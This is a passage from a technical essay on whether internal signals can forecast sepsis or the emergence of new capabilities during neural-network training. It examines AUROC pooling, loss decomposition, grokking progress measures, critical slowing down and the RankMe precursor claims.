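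The team scored the model three times, each time including fewer of its predictions.

| Predictions included | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the criteria were met | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the first relevant order | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Before clinicians had acted, the model did no better than chance. About 5% of the patients it flagged later developed sepsis, the same share as among all patients. Similarly, *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) found that the model's alerts had a median lead of 0 minutes in two county emergency departments.

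The Epic model used antibiotics as one of its inputs, so its score could rise because a doctor had already begun treatment. That doesn't explain the whole drop in AUROC when later predictions are removed. Kamran and colleagues also built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but no orders. Without the later predictions, its AUROC fell by 0.09, from 0.60 to 0.51, while the Epic model's fell by 0.15. Earlier predictions are harder anyway because the record contains less information. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (Yang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) adds that removing later predictions also changes which patients and periods enter the calculation, so the size of the drop cannot measure how much the model relied on clinicians' judgment.

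These results are for the first version of the model. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the second version on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems, and it passed a test of early prediction that the first had failed. Its AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92 for predictions made before patients met the sepsis criteria, and between 0.80 and 0.90 for predictions made before the first relevant order. The median lead time before that order ranged from 1.4 to 7.1 hours.

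The result of such a test can depend on which medical order the researcher treats as the sign that doctors have recognised the problem. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, evaluated a locally trained copy of the second version. Under Sepsis-3, a widely used definition, removing predictions made after an order for blood cultures or antibiotics did not lower the AUROC, as expected, because the study dated Sepsis-3 cases from the culture or the antibiotics. Removing predictions made after the first lactate order lowered it from 0.89 to 0.75.

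Most of these AUROCs use each patient's highest score, the same summary that hides timing in the study of text loops. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) reports results for the second version on 31,951 hospital stays. The AUROC was 0.86 using each patient's highest score, but 0.62 when predictions were assessed hour by hour on whether sepsis followed within eight hours. Wong and colleagues found a smaller gap, with AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.85 for individual predictions over a 12-hour horizon.

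The official onset can also come too late to be a useful reference. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* reports a survey in which 153 clinicians reviewed descriptions based on eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the Sepsis-3 onset. For a patient who fits that average, an alarm 3 hours before the official onset comes 4 hours after clinicians would have started treatment.

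Yang and colleagues propose that independent reviewers judge whether a patient's decline was already recognisable at a given hour, using only the records available at that hour. An alarm is a forecast if it comes before the decline was recognisable, and a nowcast if it comes later but before doctors notice the decline and act. Both kinds of alarm come before the official onset, so lead time alone cannot distinguish them.

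### Pooling examples from before and after the onset

In both fields, a monitor can earn a high score from examples in which the failure is already under way. The size of this effect is easy to calculate when every token or checkpoint counts as a separate example. If w is the share of failing examples that come before the onset, and the healthy examples are the same throughout, then

pooled AUROC = w × (AUROC before the onset) + (1 − w) × (AUROC after it).

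A typical loop on Apertus fills about 3,276 tokens, and the window in which the team wanted a warning has 256. Tokens from both count as failing examples, so the warning window's share of them, w, is about 0.07. A monitor that recognised loops perfectly but did no better than chance in the warning window would have a pooled AUROC of 0.07 × 0.5 + 0.93 × 1 = 0.965.

The same arithmetic applies to checkpoints from training. Suppose a researcher labels 100 checkpoints as coming from runs that acquire a capability, and 90 of them were saved after the capability appeared. A probe that only detects the finished capability could then reach an AUROC of 0.95. To test for advance notice, the researcher should score only the ten earlier checkpoints, comparing them with checkpoints from the same training steps in runs that never acquire the capability. Otherwise, a signal that merely rises with training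 time could separate the two groups.

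## Why average loss reacts late and hidden precursors can exist

Training loss is a late warning signal because a capability can lower it only by improving the model's predictions, and by then the capability has already begun to work. Part of a mechanism may form before the whole mechanism does anything useful, so internal signals could in principle change sooner.

### What one capability adds to total loss

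Developers usually plot one loss figure, an average over all the tokens in a batch. That average is also a weighted sum over kinds of prediction, such as closing a bracket, copying a name or adding two numbers:

L = w₁ℓ₁ + w₂ℓ₂ + … + wₘℓₘ,

where each ℓ is the average loss on one kind of prediction and each w is that kind's share of all tokens. Suppose a capability affects 0.1% of tokens and improves the predictions on them by 3 nats, which multiplies the probability of the right token by about 20. Total loss then falls by 0.001 × 3 = 0.003 nats.

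A drop that small is hard to see. If the losses on individual tokens have a standard deviation of 3 nats, the average over a batch of 500,000 tokens varies by about 0.004 nats from sampling alone. The model is also improving at everything else, so if the loss is already falling by 0.0001 nats per step, a capability that forms over 500 steps makes the decline only 6% steeper. Induction, however, leaves a visible bump in the loss curve, presumably because ordinary text often repeats itself, so copying affects a much larger share of tokens.

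Averaging over more text would reduce the noise but wouldn't make the loss react earlier, because the capability's term doesn't change until the model gets better at predicting the tokens that depend on it. Unless another term happens to change first, the only advance warning is the interval between the first small improvement and the stated standard, for example between 5% and 50% accuracy.

Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, show how sharp changes disappear into a smooth average. They trained a network on 64 small tasks that appeared with different frequencies. The loss on each task dropped abruptly, but at different times, and the drop in the weighted average was 22.6 times as broad as that of the median task. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, had proposed a similar account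 of language models, in which models learn discrete skills in order of how often the training data uses them. In the simplest version, the time to learn a skill is inversely proportional to its frequency. Minniti and colleagues add difficulty, so that

time to learn ∝ difficulty / frequency,

where difficulty depends on what the network has already learned. In their 64 tasks, which were equally complex, the more frequent ones generally came first, with a rank correlation of −0.80 between frequency and learning time. A developer could make such a rough forecast of the order from the training data alone, with no internal signal.

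Splitting up the loss can also reveal these changes. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) does this for a model learning to add three-digit numbers. Grouping examples by the shape of their loss curves separated the digit positions. When each example's loss was also split according to the direction in which the weights were moving, the skill of carrying a digit appeared as well. But choosing the directions requires checkpoints from the whole run, so in this form the method can only be used after training.

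### How loss can rank runs correctly and still warn late

Suppose that runs with the same settings follow the same loss curve f, except that run i reaches every point on it sᵢ steps later:

Lᵢ(t) = f(t − sᵢ).

For any landmark on the curve, such as the point where loss first falls below 3.2, let u be the step at which the unshifted curve reaches it and e the step at which the capability arrives. Run i reaches the landmark at u + sᵢ and gains the capability at e + sᵢ. The runs reach the landmark in the same order as they gain the capability, so the rank correlation is exactly 1. The lead is e − u in every run, so it depends only on how early the landmark lies on the curve.

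The result is much the same if slower runs stretch the curve instead of shifting it. If run i takes cᵢ times as long to reach every point, its lead is cᵢ(e − u), so slower runs have longer leads, but the order of the runs is still right.

This would explain how Howe's training-loss rule could rank runs well with a lead of only about 50 steps. It also limits what a high rank correlation can show about an internal signal, because any quantity whose curve shifts along with the run will rank the events correctly, whether or not it is part of the mechanism behind the capability.

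An evaluator can't simply choose an earlier landmark, because real loss curves don't shift as a whole. All runs start at roughly the same loss and tend to learn the most common patterns at about the same pace, so they reach a very early landmark at nearly the same step, which makes it useless for ranking them. Later landmarks may also be hard to date, because the error in the date is roughly the noise in the loss divided by the slope of the curve. With noise of 0.004 nats, a slope of 0.0001 nats per step gives an error of about 40 steps. A flatter stretch with a slope of 0.00001 gives an error of about 400 steps, enough to put runs in the wrong order if their events are a few hundred steps apart.

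### Scores that hide gradual improvement

Some progress is hidden only by the way a test is scored. The Stanford researchers whose rescoring of addition CSET describes were Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*. If a model gets each token of an answer right with probability p, and its errors are independent, its chance of getting all L tokens right is

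accuracy ≈ p^L.

For a five-digit answer with one token per digit, that gives:

| Chance of getting each digit right | Chance of getting the whole answer right |
|---|---|
| 30% | 0.2% |
| 50% | 3% |
| 70% | 17% |
| 87% | 50% |
| 95% | 77% |

Steady improvement in the left column appears as a late jump in the right one. A small test exaggerates the effect. A model that gets each digit right 30% of the time has about a 78% chance of getting every question wrong on a 100-question test. When Schaeffer and colleagues generated more arithmetic questions, even small GPT-3 models that had seemed unable to do the tasks scored above chance. They also found that two all-or-nothing scores, exact match and multiple choice, accounted for more than 92% of the emergent abilities previously identified in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests.

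A forecaster can often get early warning without looking inside the model. If the event is 50% accuracy on five-digit answers, an alarm set at 50% per-digit accuracy goes off when whole-answer accuracy is still about 3%. Forecasters should credit an internal signal with extra predictive value only if it beats this simpler alarm.

Smoother scoring doesn't remove every jump. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) scored models on addition by their largest loss on any token of the answer, a measure with no threshold, and the results from different seeds still fell into two clusters. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) still found a sharp turning point on two exam-style benchmarks when it used two continuous scores. The sharp changes that Barez and colleagues report inside single runs include changes in the models' internal representations,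 which the choice of test score could not have caused.

### Mechanisms that need several parts

When a mechanism works only if all its parts do, one part can grow a long way with almost no effect on behaviour. Take a mechanism with two parts, A and B, whose benefit is proportional to the product of their strengths. The complete mechanism improves 0.1% of tokens by 3 nats, as before. (The strengths are invented.)

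| Stage | Strength of A | Strength of B | A × B | Fall in total loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.002 | 0.000006 |
| A mostly built | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.018 | 0.00005 |
| B half built | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.0014 |
| Both built | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.0027 |

By the second row, a direct measurement of A would show most of its growth, while total loss has fallen by 0.00005 nats. The product also explains why B may then form quickly. The benefit of strengthening B slightly is proportional to A, so training pushes B 9 times harder once A has risen from 0.10 to 0.90. But strengthening A brings little benefit while B is near zero, so something else must make A grow first. A might be useful for other predictions, as the previous-token head was in Howe's artificial language.

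Whether the task's own loss falls when a model learns the first part depends on how the parts combine. Minniti and colleagues trained a network on tasks whose answer is 0 if two hidden bits are both 1, and 1 otherwise. A model that can compute neither bit does best by assigning 75% probability to 1, which gives a loss of 0.81 bits. Once it can compute one bit, it can predict the answer with certainty when that bit is 0 but only with 50% probability when it is 1, so its loss averages 0.5 bits. The loss on one of these tasks paused near 0.5 bits before falling to zero, a visible sign that the network had learned part of the computation. If the answer had instead been whether the two bits differ, computing one of them would not have helped, and the loss would have stayed at 1 bit until the network could compute both.

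A network also doesn't always learn the parts of a task before the whole. In another of the team's experiments, the network could learn a composite task either by building on a simpler one or directly. It learned the simpler task first when the composite appeared 1.1 times as often in training, but usually learned the composite first when it appeared 5 times as often. A monitor that relied on the simpler skill appearing first would have missed most of those cases.

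### Sparse parity

*Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) studies training using sparse parity, the clearest mathematical case of hidden progress. In this problem, a network receives n random bits and must output whether the number of ones in k particular positions is odd or even, without being given the positions. With 50 bits and 3 relevant positions, there are 19,600 possible sets of positions, and a guess with two of the three right does no better than chance.

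Many kinds of network solved the puzzle anyway, usually after a long plateau at chance followed by rapid improvement. In a million training runs, no network succeeded much earlier than the typical time. Blind search could not explain this, because a search that tries sets at random is as likely to succeed on its first try as on any later one. Runs with the same starting weights but different random data also took similar times, so the starting weights largely determined when a network would succeed.

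The explanation is that the first training steps push harder on the weights of the relevant inputs. Consider a single artificial neuron with five inputs, two of them relevant, and equal starting weights. It can't solve the puzzle, but averaged over all 32 possible strings, the push from training is 0.1875 on each relevant weight and 0.0625 on each irrelevant one. These are the sizes of two Fourier coefficients, which measure how closely a function tracks the parity of a given set of inputs, and the difference between them is called the Fourier gap. Because of this gap, training can strengthen the weights of the relevant inputs while the answers are still no better than chance. In experiments with a different type of neuron, Barak and colleagues saw the gap grow as training went on.

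Their main theorem doesn't cover that growth, because it assumes so many examples per step that the right positions stand out after a single step. It shows that a two-layer network will learn the puzzle if the number of relevant positions is even, the starting weights have equal size and random signs, and the number of examples per step grows like nᵏ. For 51 bits and 4 relevant positions, nᵏ is about 6.8 million. The networks in the experiments learned from between 1 and 1,024 examples per step, and often had other kinds of starting weights.

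A separate theorem does cover the plateau, for a simplified network that multiplies several sums together. Each sum covers its own group of inputs, and one input in each group is relevant. With three groups, noise-free training and relevant weights that all start at the same positive size v₀, every relevant weight v obeys

dv/dt = v², which gives v(t) = 1/(T − t), with T = 1/v₀.

The irrelevant weights stay at their initial values. If all weights start at size 1 and each group has 10,000 irrelevant inputs, accuracy changes as follows.

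| Share of training time elapsed | Relevant weight | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 50.0% |
| 50% | 2 | 50.0% |
| 90% | 10 | 50.0% |
| 98% | 50 | 52.8% |
| 99% | 100 | 66% |
| 99.7% | 300 | 99.6% |

Accuracy hardly changes for 98% of the time, but the weight v gives an exact forecast throughout because the time remaining is always 1/v. The equation also produces the shifted curves described above. A run that starts at v₀ = 0.5 follows the same path as one that starts at v₀ = 1, one unit of time later.

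To read the forecast from v or the Fourier gap, an observer must already know which inputs are relevant. Nobody knows that in advance for an unfamiliar capability in a language model. Barak and colleagues also tried a measure that doesn't require this knowledge, the largest change in any weight since the start of training. It rose steadily during the plateau and behaved differently when the network trained on pure noise, which served as a kind of negative run.

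They call such quantities progress measures, but the definition requires only that a quantity carry some information about the time remaining. Even the step count would qualify in a search that works through a fixed list of sets. Researchers have since proposed many progress measures for grokking, a delay in which a model fits its training data long before it does well on new examples. A quantity can meet the definition and still give late warnings or frequent false alarms.

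### Critical slowing down

The warning signals that ecologists look for in lakes and fisheries rest on a different theory. It concerns a system that sits near a stable state while small random shocks keep disturbing it. If x is the distance from the stable state,

dx/dt = −αx + ση,

where α is the recovery rate, η is random noise and σ is the strength of the noise. The larger α is, the faster the system returns after a shock. From this equation it follows that

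variance of x = σ²/(2α), and autocorrelation over a time τ = e^(−ατ).

As the stable state weakens, α falls towards zero, so the system wanders further and its successive values become more alike. This is critical slowing down. With σ fixed at 0.1, the figures are:

| Recovery rate α | Variance | Autocorrelation over one time unit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005 | 0.37 |
| 0.25 | 0.020 | 0.78 |
| 0.04 | 0.125 | 0.96 |

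Variance and autocorrelation must rise together, since neither is a sufficient signal alone. Ditlevsen and Johnsen (2010) point out in *Tipping points* that stronger noise would raise the variance but leave the autocorrelation unchanged.

They also simulated two versions of a system with two stable states. In the first, an outside change gradually removed the state the system occupied, and both signals rose before the system jumped. In the second, conditions stayed fixed but the noise was stronger, and a run of random shocks eventually pushed the system into the other state. α never fell in this version, so there was no warning.

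Ditlevsen and Johnsen then examined the Dansgaard–Oeschger events, abrupt warmings of Greenland during the last ice age. An ice core showed no significant rise in either signal before any of them, and they concluded that noise had caused the jumps and that such events are barely predictable. However, *Dansgaard-Oeschger events* (Cimatoribus, Drijfhout and colleagues, 2011) found weak warning signals when the events were considered together. *Direct test for critical slowing down before Dansgaard-Oeschger events* (Lohmann, 2025) measured directly how the climate recovered from hundreds of volcanic eruptions. Recovery did not slow as the warmings approached, which supports Ditlevsen and Johnsen, though several records showed slower recovery before the abrupt coolings that ended the warm periods.

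Even a change that is under way may give the wrong signal or a late one. *Critical speeding up as an early warning signal of regime switching* (Titus and Watson, 2019) describes systems in which the stable state becomes narrower and steeper before the switch, so variance and autocorrelation both fall. *Understanding early indicators of critical transitions in power systems from autocorrelation functions* (Ghanavati, Hines and colleagues, 2013) found that slowing down occurs in electrical power networks, but its signs sometimes appear only very close to the transition. Voltage variance was a more dependable warning.

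### When slowing down could apply to training

Researchers often call the sudden arrival of a capability a phase transition. This suggests a possible link to critical slowing down, in which a system takes longer to recover from a shock as it nears a transition. Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, relay a caution that "phase transition" is a metaphor here, because training is far from the equilibrium that physicists assume. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) fits a power law to the time remaining before grokking and calls it consistent with critical slowing down. But this fit doesn't test the theory, because it doesn't measure recovery time after a shock.

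The equations apply only if the model settles into a stable state during the plateau and some slow change then weakens that state. The simplified parity network never settles, because its relevant weights grow from the start. It therefore has no recovery to slow down, even though its success is perfectly predictable. The noise would also have to stay roughly constant, but developers usually change the learning rate on a schedule, which by itself changes the size of the fluctuations. Finally, the researcher would have to measure something that moves in the direction in which the model is losing stability, and most measurements of a model with millions or billions of weights could miss that direction.

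Lohmann's approach suggests a more direct test, which would be easier to run on a neural network than on the climate. A researcher could copy a checkpoint, slightly disturb the copy's weights, train both versions on the same data and count the steps until they behave alike again. If critical slowing down precedes a capability, that count should rise from checkpoint to checkpoint before the capability appears, but not in the same way in negative runs.

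## Looking back through finished training runs

Most evidence that internal signals change before a capability appears comes from training runs that had already ended. A researcher takes the saved checkpoints of a run in which the capability appeared, computes a signal at each one, and checks whether it changed before the test scores did. Barez and colleagues find that nearly all the published demonstrations work this way. The method can show the order of events inside a network, but the researcher already knows the outcome when choosing the signal, the dates and the runs. Each of these choices can make a signal look more useful as a warning than it would have been at the time.

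### The network that learned modular addition

The best-understood case is a small network that learned to add. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained one-layer versions of the transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on addition modulo 113. Sums wrap round as hours do on a clock, so 100 + 20 gives 7. The training set held 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon got every training pair right, but it got the rest right only after about 10,000 epochs. An epoch is one pass through the training data, which here is a single training step.

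Nanda and colleagues then worked out the procedure that the finished network used to add a and b:

1. Place each number on a circle by turning it into an angle, wa or wb, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number called the frequency.
2. Combine the two angles into w(a + b), using identities such as cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb).
3. For every possible answer c, compute cos(w(a + b − c)). This equals 1 when c is the right answer and is smaller otherwise.

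With a single frequency, the right answer scores 1 and the best wrong answer scores 0.998, so the network added up the results for five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the best wrong answer about 2.6. Removing these five frequencies from the network's output reduced its performance to chance, while removing everything else slightly improved it. This is strong evidence that the team had found the mechanism the network uses.

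The team used this mechanism to define two progress measures. Restricted loss is the loss when only the five frequencies are kept in the output, so it falls as the general method starts to work. Excluded loss is the loss on the training examples when the five frequencies are removed, so it rises as the network stops relying on memory. The two measures divide the main run into three phases.

| Phase | Epochs | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | Test loss |
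|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | High | Falls | High |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Starts to fall | Rises | Still high |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Keeps falling | Levels off | Drops suddenly |

The network developed the general method over about 8,000 epochs, while its test loss hardly changed. In the cleanup phase, weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every training step, removed what remained of the memorised answers.

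An observer during training would not have had 8,000 epochs of warning, because computing restricted loss requires knowing which five frequencies to keep, and the team identified those from the final network. At epoch 2,000, nobody would have known which to pick from about 3.8 million possible sets of five among the 56 frequencies.

Measures that required less hindsight gave later or vaguer warnings. Nanda and colleagues also tracked how strongly the network concentrated on a few frequencies, which doesn't require knowing which ones. That figure rose sharply only during cleanup, when test loss was already dropping. Computing the sum of the squared weights requires no knowledge of the mechanism, and the sum fell smoothly during circuit formation, but researchers can't tell from that decline what the network is learning. Nanda and colleagues write that they have no general criterion for predicting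 when the transition will happen.

### A lead of 50 epochs on another task

Restricted loss gave far less advance warning in *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking* (Lin and Wang, 2026), which adapted it to parity matching. In this task, a network receives two whole numbers from 0 to 47 and must decide whether they have the same parity (both even or both odd). The network in their example run fitted its training data by epoch 375 but did not reach 95% accuracy on new pairs until epoch 9,625.

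The right rule makes a checkerboard pattern on a 48-by-48 grid of all possible pairs, and restricted loss uses only the part of the network's output that matches this pattern. Since the pattern follows from the task, a researcher could compute this version during training. In the four runs that Lin and Wang examined, restricted loss began to fall only about 50 epochs before test loss did. They measured test performance every 25 epochs at this stage, so the lead was about two measurements.

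Other progress measures did no better. Barak and colleagues saw the weights move steadily further from their starting values on sparse parity, but here that distance levelled off early. The checkerboard pattern appeared in the last hidden layer only when test loss began to fall. The total size of the weights had fallen for thousands of epochs in the modular addition run, but here it stayed within about 4% of its starting value for most of the plateau.

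Restricted loss moved first on both tasks, by roughly 8,000 epochs on one and 50 on the other. The lead on one task is therefore a poor guide to the lead on another, even for small networks and similar measures.

### Weight-decay pulses

Lin and Wang found a much earlier change by disturbing the runs. Weight decay in the parity-matching runs shrank every weight by 0.5% per epoch. At a chosen epoch, they copied the full state of the run and raised or lowered the weight-decay setting by up to a twentieth for 500 epochs. They then restored the normal setting and trained this branch until it generalised. The result of each such pulse is

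ΔT = generalisation time with the pulse − generalisation time without it,

which is negative if the pulse made the network generalise sooner.

In the example run, they started pulses at 331 different epochs and tried ten strengths at each, making 3,310 branches. Pulses that began before about epoch 5,000 had no consistent effect on when the network generalised. Between epochs 5,000 and 5,500, a consistent pattern emerged, with larger increases in weight decay making the network generalise sooner and larger decreases delaying it. At that point, accuracy on new pairs was still at chance and would not reach 90% for roughly another 4,000 epochs.

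After an early pulse, the branch often ended in a separate solution from the original run's, meaning that blending the two sets of weights gave a network with high test loss. After a late pulse, the blended networks worked about as well as the originals. Late pulses thus changed when the network generalised but had much less influence on which solution it reached. This is good evidence that training had entered a new regime long before the test scores changed.

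Nobody could have used that evidence at epoch 5,500, however, because computing ΔT requires knowing when each branch generalises, and most of the training up to that point was still to come. A developer with spare computers could run the branches ahead of the main run, but then a single undisturbed branch would be enough, because the developer could watch it acquire the capability. A test based on recovery from a disturbance, like the one Lohmann's work suggests, might be faster because it needs only enough training for the disturbed copy to behave like the original again.

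ΔT is also undefined in a run that never generalises, so the method cannot produce a false alarm. Lin and Wang trained 1,000 parity-matching networks, and 177 finished with at least 95% test accuracy. They kept the 105 that also had a plateau of at least 5,000 epochs and a fairly sharp rise in accuracy, and analysed the first 30. The ordering probably did not come from this selection, since it also appeared in 16 unscreened modular addition runs. But its timing depends on the setting. When they replaced weight decay with a penalty on the absolute size of the weights, a clear ordering by strength appeared only closer to generalisation.

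### The local learning coefficient

Restricted loss requires knowledge of the task, and the pulses require the date of the event. The local learning coefficient requires neither. It measures how freely a network's weights can change near their current values without making the loss much worse. Suppose the weights are at a minimum of the loss, and let V(ε) be the volume of nearby settings whose loss is at most ε higher. Apart from a logarithmic factor, as ε shrinks towards zero,

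V(ε) ≈ c × ε^λ,

where c is a constant and λ is the local learning coefficient.

With a single weight w and a loss of w², the values that keep the loss within ε run from −√ε to √ε, so the coefficient λ is 1/2. A loss of w⁴ has a flatter bottom, and λ is 1/4. If ε becomes 100 times smaller, the acceptable range becomes 10 times narrower for w² but only about 3 times narrower for w⁴. A lower λ therefore means that the weights can change more while the loss stays within ε. Nobody can directly compute the volume of acceptable weights for a model with millions of them, so researchers change the weights in small random steps near a checkpoint and measure how much the loss rises on average.

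Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, estimated the coefficient throughout the training of a language model with about 3 million parameters. They divided training into five stages at the points where the curve briefly levelled off, and looked for changes in the model during each stage.

| Stage | What the model was learning |
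|---|---|
| 1 | Common pairs of tokens |
| 2 | Longer common patterns |
| 3 | Previous-token heads begin to form |
| 4 | Induction heads begin to form |
| 5 | Not identified |

The match with known events is impressive for a measure that uses no information about attention heads. It puts the previous-token heads before the induction heads, as in Howe's experiments, and the team found similar stages with other seeds. But the curve alone shows only that something in the model is changing. To find out what, the team had to measure token patterns and attention heads separately, and the tests in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy* were chosen for mechanisms that researchers already knew. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) notes that the main changes in the fifth stage remain undetermined.

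The stage boundaries also depend on later data. Hoogland and colleagues smoothed the curve before looking for places where it was nearly flat. Someone watching the run live would need several more measurements to tell a real pause from noise, and by then the next stage would have begun. Even if they could identify a stage immediately, they would mostly be nowcasting, because the stages coincide with the changes in the model. Barez and colleagues conclude that nobody has yet used the coefficient to predict a transition before it happened.

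### Two versions of the RankMe result

The strongest claim of an early internal signal in these studies concerns RankMe. To compute it, Billa ran 200 examples of a task through a network and collected the activations of the final layer in a table with one row per example. A standard decomposition of the table gives a list of singular values, which measure how much the activations vary along each of several independent directions. If pᵢ is the share of the total belonging to direction i, then

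RankMe = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ).

Four directions with equal shares give a RankMe of 4. If one direction has 97% and the other three have 1% each, RankMe is about 1.2, because the activations vary almost entirely along one direction.

The two versions of Billa's paper, both from 2026, reach different conclusions about early warning. Version 1 used lagged correlation, which slides one curve along another to find the delay at which they match best. It compared 13 measures, and none of them came before the capability in more than 69% of cases across all model sizes. The lowest value RankMe reached correlated with the order in which a network learned its tasks (0.57 to 0.90), but most of that correlation came from the difference between easy and hard tasks.

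Predictions of finer timing were poor in version 1. They were right only 26% of the time when two tasks swapped places in the learning order between model sizes, and 27% of the time among the easy tasks, both below the roughly 50% expected from random guessing. Version 1 also found no consistent precursor in Pythia, a family of open language models with many public checkpoints.

Version 2 reports the 100% precursor rate for addition, modular arithmetic and multiplication, which Billa calls the hard tasks. It counts a success whenever RankMe reaches its minimum before the model learns the task. The result held for six model sizes and three seeds at the middle level of difficulty. Version 2 also reports a lead of about 49,000 steps on a logical deduction task in Pythia-2.8B, a model with 2.8 billion parameters.

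### Whether the collapse could have come second

The 100% figure would be informative only if RankMe could have reached its minimum too late. Since its early collapse always came within roughly the first 1,000 steps, a rule that raises an alarm at step 1,000 without measuring the network should do about as well. Billa lists learning dates for all three difficulty levels, which are enough to score such a rule.

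| Model size (parameters) | Hard tasks learned after RankMe's minimum | Hard tasks learned after step 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 405,000 | 100% | 8 of 8 (100%) |
| 1.8 million | 100% | 9 of 9 (100%) |
| 7.4 million | 100% | 9 of 9 (100%) |
| 25.2 million | 89% | 8 of 9 (89%) |
| 85 million | 89% | 8 of 9 (89%) |

The step count does exactly as well as RankMe at every size. Both of the rule's failures are on one-digit multiplication, which the larger networks learned at steps 900 and 500, during the collapse. RankMe probably fails on the same task. The 100% figure for all sizes excludes these cases because it covers only the middle difficulty level.

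Billa searched for the minimum only in the first 10,000 steps, so it had to come before any capability that appeared later, and the test could not fail for those tasks. For example, the networks took between 43,000 and 56,000 steps to learn to multiply two two-digit numbers.

The same criterion would also make the local learning coefficient look like a perfect predictor. In Billa's smallest network, the coefficient peaked at around step 400, and the network learned its first hard task at step 1,600. Billa does not count this peak as a precursor because the coefficient then declined continuously, without a distinct transition. But the peak comes first as reliably as RankMe's minimum does. Another measure in the comparison, the effective rank of the gradients (how much the weight changes differ from example to example), reached its minimum between steps 5,700 and 9,400, so late that it came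 before the event in only 38% of cases.

### The same collapse with and without the capability

The smallest of Billa's networks never reached 50% accuracy on two-digit multiplication in 100,000 steps, although its activations on multiplication collapsed early like all the others. Billa leaves this case out of the precursor rate, which is defined only for tasks that the network learned, but an evaluator counting false alarms would have to include it. The network may have been able to learn the task eventually, since it did so at step 84,000 in another experiment, where Billa froze one layer for the first 1,000 steps.

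The comparison between two Pythia models is clearer still. On logical deduction, their histories were as follows.

| | Pythia-410M | Pythia-2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| RankMe minimum | 6.8, at step 32 | 7.8, at step 32 |
| RankMe recovers | By step 1,000 | By step 1,000 |
| Later accuracy | Peaks at 28%, then falls to 4% | 24% at step 50,000, 50% at step 143,000 |

An alarm based on the collapse would have gone off at the same step in both models and would have been right for at most one of them.

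The lead of 49,000 steps runs from RankMe's recovery at about step 1,000 to step 50,000, when the larger model's accuracy was 24%. Accuracy reached 50% only at step 143,000, the end of Pythia's training, so the capability could not meet Billa's standard for the small networks of at least 50% accuracy at three checkpoints in a row. Measuring to step 143,000 instead would make the lead about 142,000 steps, but it would not make the signal more useful, because when a signal always changes near the start of training, the length of its lead depends almost entirely on how late the capability arrives.

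Billa also chose logical deduction after testing seven additional benchmarks to find one that the larger model learned late. The seven original benchmarks showed no precursor. Billa had expected this, reasoning that models learn easy tasks too early for a gap to form. But someone watching a training run in progress would not know in advance which tasks the model will eventually learn, or how late.

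RankMe may still be useful for studying how networks organise information. For modular arithmetic, it fell to about 2 across a 370-fold range of network sizes. Billa links this to the circle that Nanda and colleagues found, since a point on a circle has two coordinates. Early in training, RankMe also separated easy tasks from hard ones 93% of the time, though it could not order tasks within either group. Version 2 adds evidence from linear probes, which could extract answers from the activations before the network could give them.

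### What comparison runs would add

One study of grokking did compare its signal between runs that generalised and runs that failed to. *Information-Theoretic Progress Measures reveal Grokking is an Emergent Phase Transition* (Clauw, Stramaglia and Marinazzo, 2024) measured synergy, the information that groups of neurons carry jointly but not individually. Synergy can be computed without knowing the task's solution. The researchers trained small networks on addition modulo 97, with five seeds for each setting. At weight-decay settings of 0.1 and 2, synergy had a small peak early in training and the networks later generalised. At settings of 10 and 50, synergy was lower and the networks never generalised.

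The networks that failed had much stronger weight decay, so anyone who knew the settings could already have told the two groups apart. Synergy could add to a forecast only if it separated successes from failures among runs with the same settings. Clauw and colleagues list among their contributions that early peaks can predict whether grokking occurs. They are more cautious when discussing their results, where they write that the peaks "might be indicative" of grokking and ask for more models and statistical tests.

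Barez and colleagues describe two studies of language models in which internal components formed before performance improved. In one, attention patterns that follow sentence structure formed before scores on a grammar test improved. In the other, the components that recall facts formed during a plateau in factual knowledge, shortly before rapid improvement. These findings make it more plausible that such hidden construction happens outside toy problems. But neither finding gives a false-alarm rate, because that requires runs in which the components formed and the capability did not follow.

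Looking back can therefore show that one part of a network changed before its behaviour did, and the evidence for this is very strong in modular addition. It cannot show how often the same internal change occurs without a later change in behaviour, or whether anyone could have recognised it in time. The 1,000 parity-matching networks that Lin and Wang trained would be well suited to studying both questions. They shared the same settings, and 823 of them had not reached 95% test accuracy by epoch 10,000. A researcher could follow Howe's protocol, using some runs to set an alarm rule and the rest to test it, but would need to train the networks for longer to separate the slow ones from those that never generalise.

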